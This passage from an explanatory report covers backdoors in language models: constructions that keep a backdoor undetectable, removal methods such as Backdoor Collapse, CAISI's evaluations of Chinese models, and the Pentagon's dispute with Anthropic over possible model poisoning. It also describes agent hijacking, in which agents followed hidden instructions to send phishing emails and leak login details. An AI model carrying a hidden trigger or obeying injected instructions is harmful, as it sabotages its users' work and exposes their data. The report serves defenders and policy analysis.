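The paper's stronger guarantee holds even against a defender who has the complete model and its training data, but it covers much simpler models. One construction uses random Fourier features, a method in which the model computes a set of random features from each input and training adjusts only how the model combines them. The attacker draws these features from a slightly different distribution that conceals a backdoor. No efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. The paper gives a similar construction for a simple network with one layer of random units, assuming that a different problem,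 sparse principal component analysis, is hard. It does not prove that a backdoor in a large language model can stay hidden from a defender who inspects the model's weights.

Continuous learning with errors is related to lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that newer encryption methods also use. Researchers have found quantum algorithms that attack certain problems on lattices with special structure. The argument that continuous learning with errors is hard relies on general lattices, which lack that structure, so these attacks do not appear to undermine the theorem. The constructions based on signatures and sparse principal component analysis do not depend on lattices.

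These results rule out any general test that could certify a model as free of backdoors just by querying it. They are less discouraging about government triggers. The signature construction works because its trigger depends on a secret key. No ordinary input will ever contain the trigger, so the attacker must find a way to put it into the victim's prompt. A trigger that responds to military code cannot have this protection, because anyone can write military code, give it to the model and examine the result, although they may need many attempts to notice a small effect.

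### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot find a trigger can try to remove it anyway. Reese and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as one reason TrojAI turned to removal in its later years. Another reason was that it is often impractical to throw away an expensive model on suspicion.

The simplest approach is to train the model further on clean data in the hope that this removes the backdoor. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, compared this with their own method. They planted backdoors in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that classified texts as positive or negative. The triggers were a word, a sentence or a paragraph.

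| Share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked, on average | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| After further training on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| After Backdoor Collapse | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Clean training barely affected two of the three models. In Mistral it almost eliminated the single-word trigger, but the paragraph-length trigger still worked every time. A buyer who fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own purposes cannot rely on this to remove any triggers already in it.

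Backdoor Collapse resembles the method of Huang and colleagues, who planted a second backdoor and then trained it out. Lin and colleagues plant two backdoors with known triggers and harmless responses. While planting them, they also push the activations for the two triggers closer together in the model's last layer. The unknown backdoor tends to move into the same region and start producing the same harmless response. They then train the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, which largely removes the unknown backdoor too. The models' accuracy on their original task changed by no more than about half a percentage point. The method also worked on backdoors planted by editing the weights directly or by corrupting human feedback, reducing their success rates to between 0% and 8.25%.

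All of these triggers were fixed tokens, and the main tests used a simple classification task. Nobody has shown that a backdoor would fail in the same way if it made a model write subtle vulnerabilities into code for one kind of customer. Even at a success rate of 4.4%, a thousand triggered requests to a coding agent would set off the backdoor about 44 times.

Lin and colleagues could calculate these percentages because they knew the triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly measure what remains after treatment, and Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem. They also note that treatment usually reduces accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model had no trigger.

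An agency could instead measure the harm it cares about by comparing the rate of flaws in code the model writes for government customers with the rate for other customers, before and after the model is modified. Hirundo did this when it removed Qwen3-Coder's political alignment. If the gap closes across many tasks and descriptions of the customer, the model has become safer for that work, even if nobody knows what caused the gap.

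## What governments have found and decided

### CAISI's search for backdoors

In July 2025, the US government gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, the job of looking for backdoors in foreign AI models. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told CAISI to work with national security agencies on the risks of using adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". It also told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and calls for a research programme on the problem, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

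Over the following year, CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models.

| Model | Date of publication | What CAISI tested |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, agent hijacking, resistance to misuse, political content |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, agent hijacking, resistance to misuse |
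| Kimi K3 (with the UK AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | Hacking ability, resistance to misuse |

The four reports on Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek V4 Pro do not describe any test for backdoors or any comparison between a model's work for a government and its work for other users. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the release that announced the 2025 results, does not mention such a test either.

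The DeepSeek evaluation compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick to get round the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. These results give an agency reason to be wary of DeepSeek, but they do not show whether the model would do worse work in an agency's normal use, because they concern deliberate misuse and political questions.

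CAISI came closest to testing whether context changes a model's behaviour when it asked Kimi K2 Thinking political questions in four languages. The model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. CAISI could look for a government trigger in much the same way, by giving a model the same coding task and changing only the customer.

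CAISI already has most of what it would need to test for hidden triggers. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the model on servers it controlled. Booz Allen reported on the same model that month but had used the Chinese models online, where the operator could have added hidden instructions. CAISI could have repeated Booz Allen's comparison without that complication. It also has a private programming test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden checks test whether the new version works. Running PortBench with and without a defence agency in the system prompt would show whether the model did worse work for the agency, although CAISI would have to add a check for vulnerabilities. CAISI also works with national security agencies, so it may be able to test models on real government code.

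CAISI measured V4 Pro's ability and cost, and found that it was about eight months behind the leading American models and cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also measured ability, and found that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. That result shows what an attacker could do with K3, but not how K3 would behave towards a government user.

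CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, still has the job of looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre may have run tests that it has not published, and any finding about a trigger in military work might be classified. IARPA's TrojAI programme therefore remains the main public source of government results on detecting backdoors, and it relied largely on models that its own testers had built.

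### Agent hijacking

CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. These results are not evidence of a backdoor, although they are easy to mistake for it.

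In what CAISI calls agent hijacking, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file in a code repository, and the agent follows it as though it came from the user. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model's training or weights.

The input that sets off a backdoor contains a cue but no instruction, so an investigator can often tell a backdoor from a prompt injection by reading what the agent read. If the agent stole a password because an email told it to, the email will contain the instruction, and the agent will behave normally once someone deletes that instruction. An agent with a government trigger would misbehave on a defence project even if no file in the project contained malicious instructions.

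Hijacking is also a general weakness of current models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Some Chinese models are harder to hijack than DeepSeek's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the best of 31 publicly known attacks never succeeded against that model, although attacks tailored by CAISI's software worked sooner against it than against closed American models.

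The two risks can combine. For example, an attacker could put a fixed-token trigger in an email that an agent will read. But a model's hijacking rate doesn't indicate whether it has a trigger.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

Members of Congress used CAISI's results on DeepSeek to argue for banning it from government devices. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the results would build support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The findings Axios lists, on cost, hijacking and political bias, may be good reasons for a ban, but none is evidence of a hidden trigger.

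The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems any AI made by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. It also limits contractors' use of that AI on defence work. The rule depends on who made the model, so officials can apply it without testing how the model behaves.

The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party had made a broader case against DeepSeek in its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee accused the app of sending users' data to China and creating security vulnerabilities, and the model of covertly censoring and manipulating information as Chinese law requires. The last accusation is about hidden behaviour, but it concerns political information, not the quality of the model's work for a government. Booz Allen's call for a ban on Chinese models in government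 systems and critical infrastructure rests on more relevant evidence, which does not show intent either.

A government can reasonably refuse a supplier without proof of sabotage. Testing can't show that a model has no trigger, and a defence ministry that distrusts a developer has little reason to accept the remaining risk when it can buy from someone else. But a ban by origin may not reach every copy of a model. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the public library Hugging Face. An agency that bans Qwen by name could still buy a product built on one of these models. Some restrictions on Chinese developers don't affect the use of their models. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, on its Entity List in January 2025. The list restricts exports to the companies on it, but CAISI could still download GLM-5.2 from Hugging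 Face like anyone else.

Some proposals would restrict open-weight models in general, and the objections to those are stronger. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, sets out what the military would lose. The Pentagon can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. Several contractors can compete to adapt and maintain the model, so the Pentagon doesn't depend on one company. Outsiders can also inspect it for flaws. The AI Action Plan also notes that many governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to the vendor of a closed model.

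Inspection is less useful against backdoors in models than against flaws in ordinary software, but some detection methods, including Microsoft's scanner, require the model's weights. A general ban on open-weight models would therefore deprive defenders of the models they can examine most thoroughly. A ban on Chinese models in defence work would avoid this problem if good American open-weight models were available. The Action Plan calls for more American open-weight models, and CSIS asks whether Chinese models would fill the gap without them.

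Other governments have restricted DeepSeek for reasons unrelated to triggers. In early 2025, Taiwan told its government agencies not to use DeepSeek because of the risk that data would reach China, and Italy's data protection authority blocked the app over its handling of personal information. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied the allegation, which concerned hardware rather than the behaviour of a model.

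### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also raised the possibility of backdoors in an American model, Anthropic's Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a high-level security clearance after 18 months of vetting. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to permit all lawful uses of the model. Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

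On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The law he relied on, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines such a risk as the possibility that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or otherwise subvert it. A planted backdoor would fit this definition well.

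The government's technical case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data. He also wrote that the Pentagon would be running a black box that a hostile party controlled and that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". He didn't allege in the memo that Claude contained a backdoor, and the court found nothing in the government's records that explained, even in outline, how one would work.

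The court understood the main concern to be that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic replied with a sworn statement from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business, and the government offered no evidence against his account of the technology. Ramasamy said that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, or see the prompts that staff typed. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by supplying a complete replacement. The military version has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't affect the model's answers. The bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

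Anthropic also denied that it wanted to control military operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that the proposed limits were based on how the models behave and where they fail, and that Anthropic was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the Pentagon's use of Claude or shut it off, before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers were warning of "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly change a new version before delivering it.

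This version of the argument concerns a backdoor built into a model's behaviour. Ramasamy's evidence about access doesn't rebut it, because the harmful behaviour would already be in the weights when the Pentagon installed them. The relevant protection is the testing that the Pentagon and its cloud providers do before approving each new version, using prompts that imitate real work. The court noted that the government's records contained no discussion of why this testing would fail to reveal hidden biases.

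The Pentagon's tests may well be better than those in published studies, since its testers know what real military prompts look like, but the tests could still miss a rare trigger. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments are one reason to think so.

However, the same is true of models from every other developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model, and the court added that many suppliers of defence software could slip an unwanted function into an update. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore rested on the government's loss of trust in the company, which it attributed to Anthropic's public criticism, its limits on use and two incidents.

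In one of these, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. In the other, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The agency could see the refusals, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. The court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice.

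On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had no articulable basis for believing that the company had tried or planned to interfere with military operations, and called the risk that it might secretly poison its model "undisputedly hypothetical". The government had also acted as though it did not believe in the danger. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. MeriTalk reported that the ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

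A second designation rests on a separate law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to Anthropic's brief to the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). In April the court refused to suspend this designation while the case continued. The judges described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in MeriTalk) and gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Their reasoning did not depend on whether Claude had a backdoor.

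At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, which supports the government's position, makes a more careful case than the one in Michael's memo. It argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier who can withhold or alter important technology, or set conditions on its use, creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This is a sensible point about depending on one company, and it would hold even if everyone knew that the model had no trigger.

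On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That argument does not require evidence that Anthropic has planted anything, only that it could. Any developer can similarly influence a model before delivering it, so the same reasoning could apply to whichever company replaces Anthropic.

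Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a congressional defence bill for the following year would stop the government from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.
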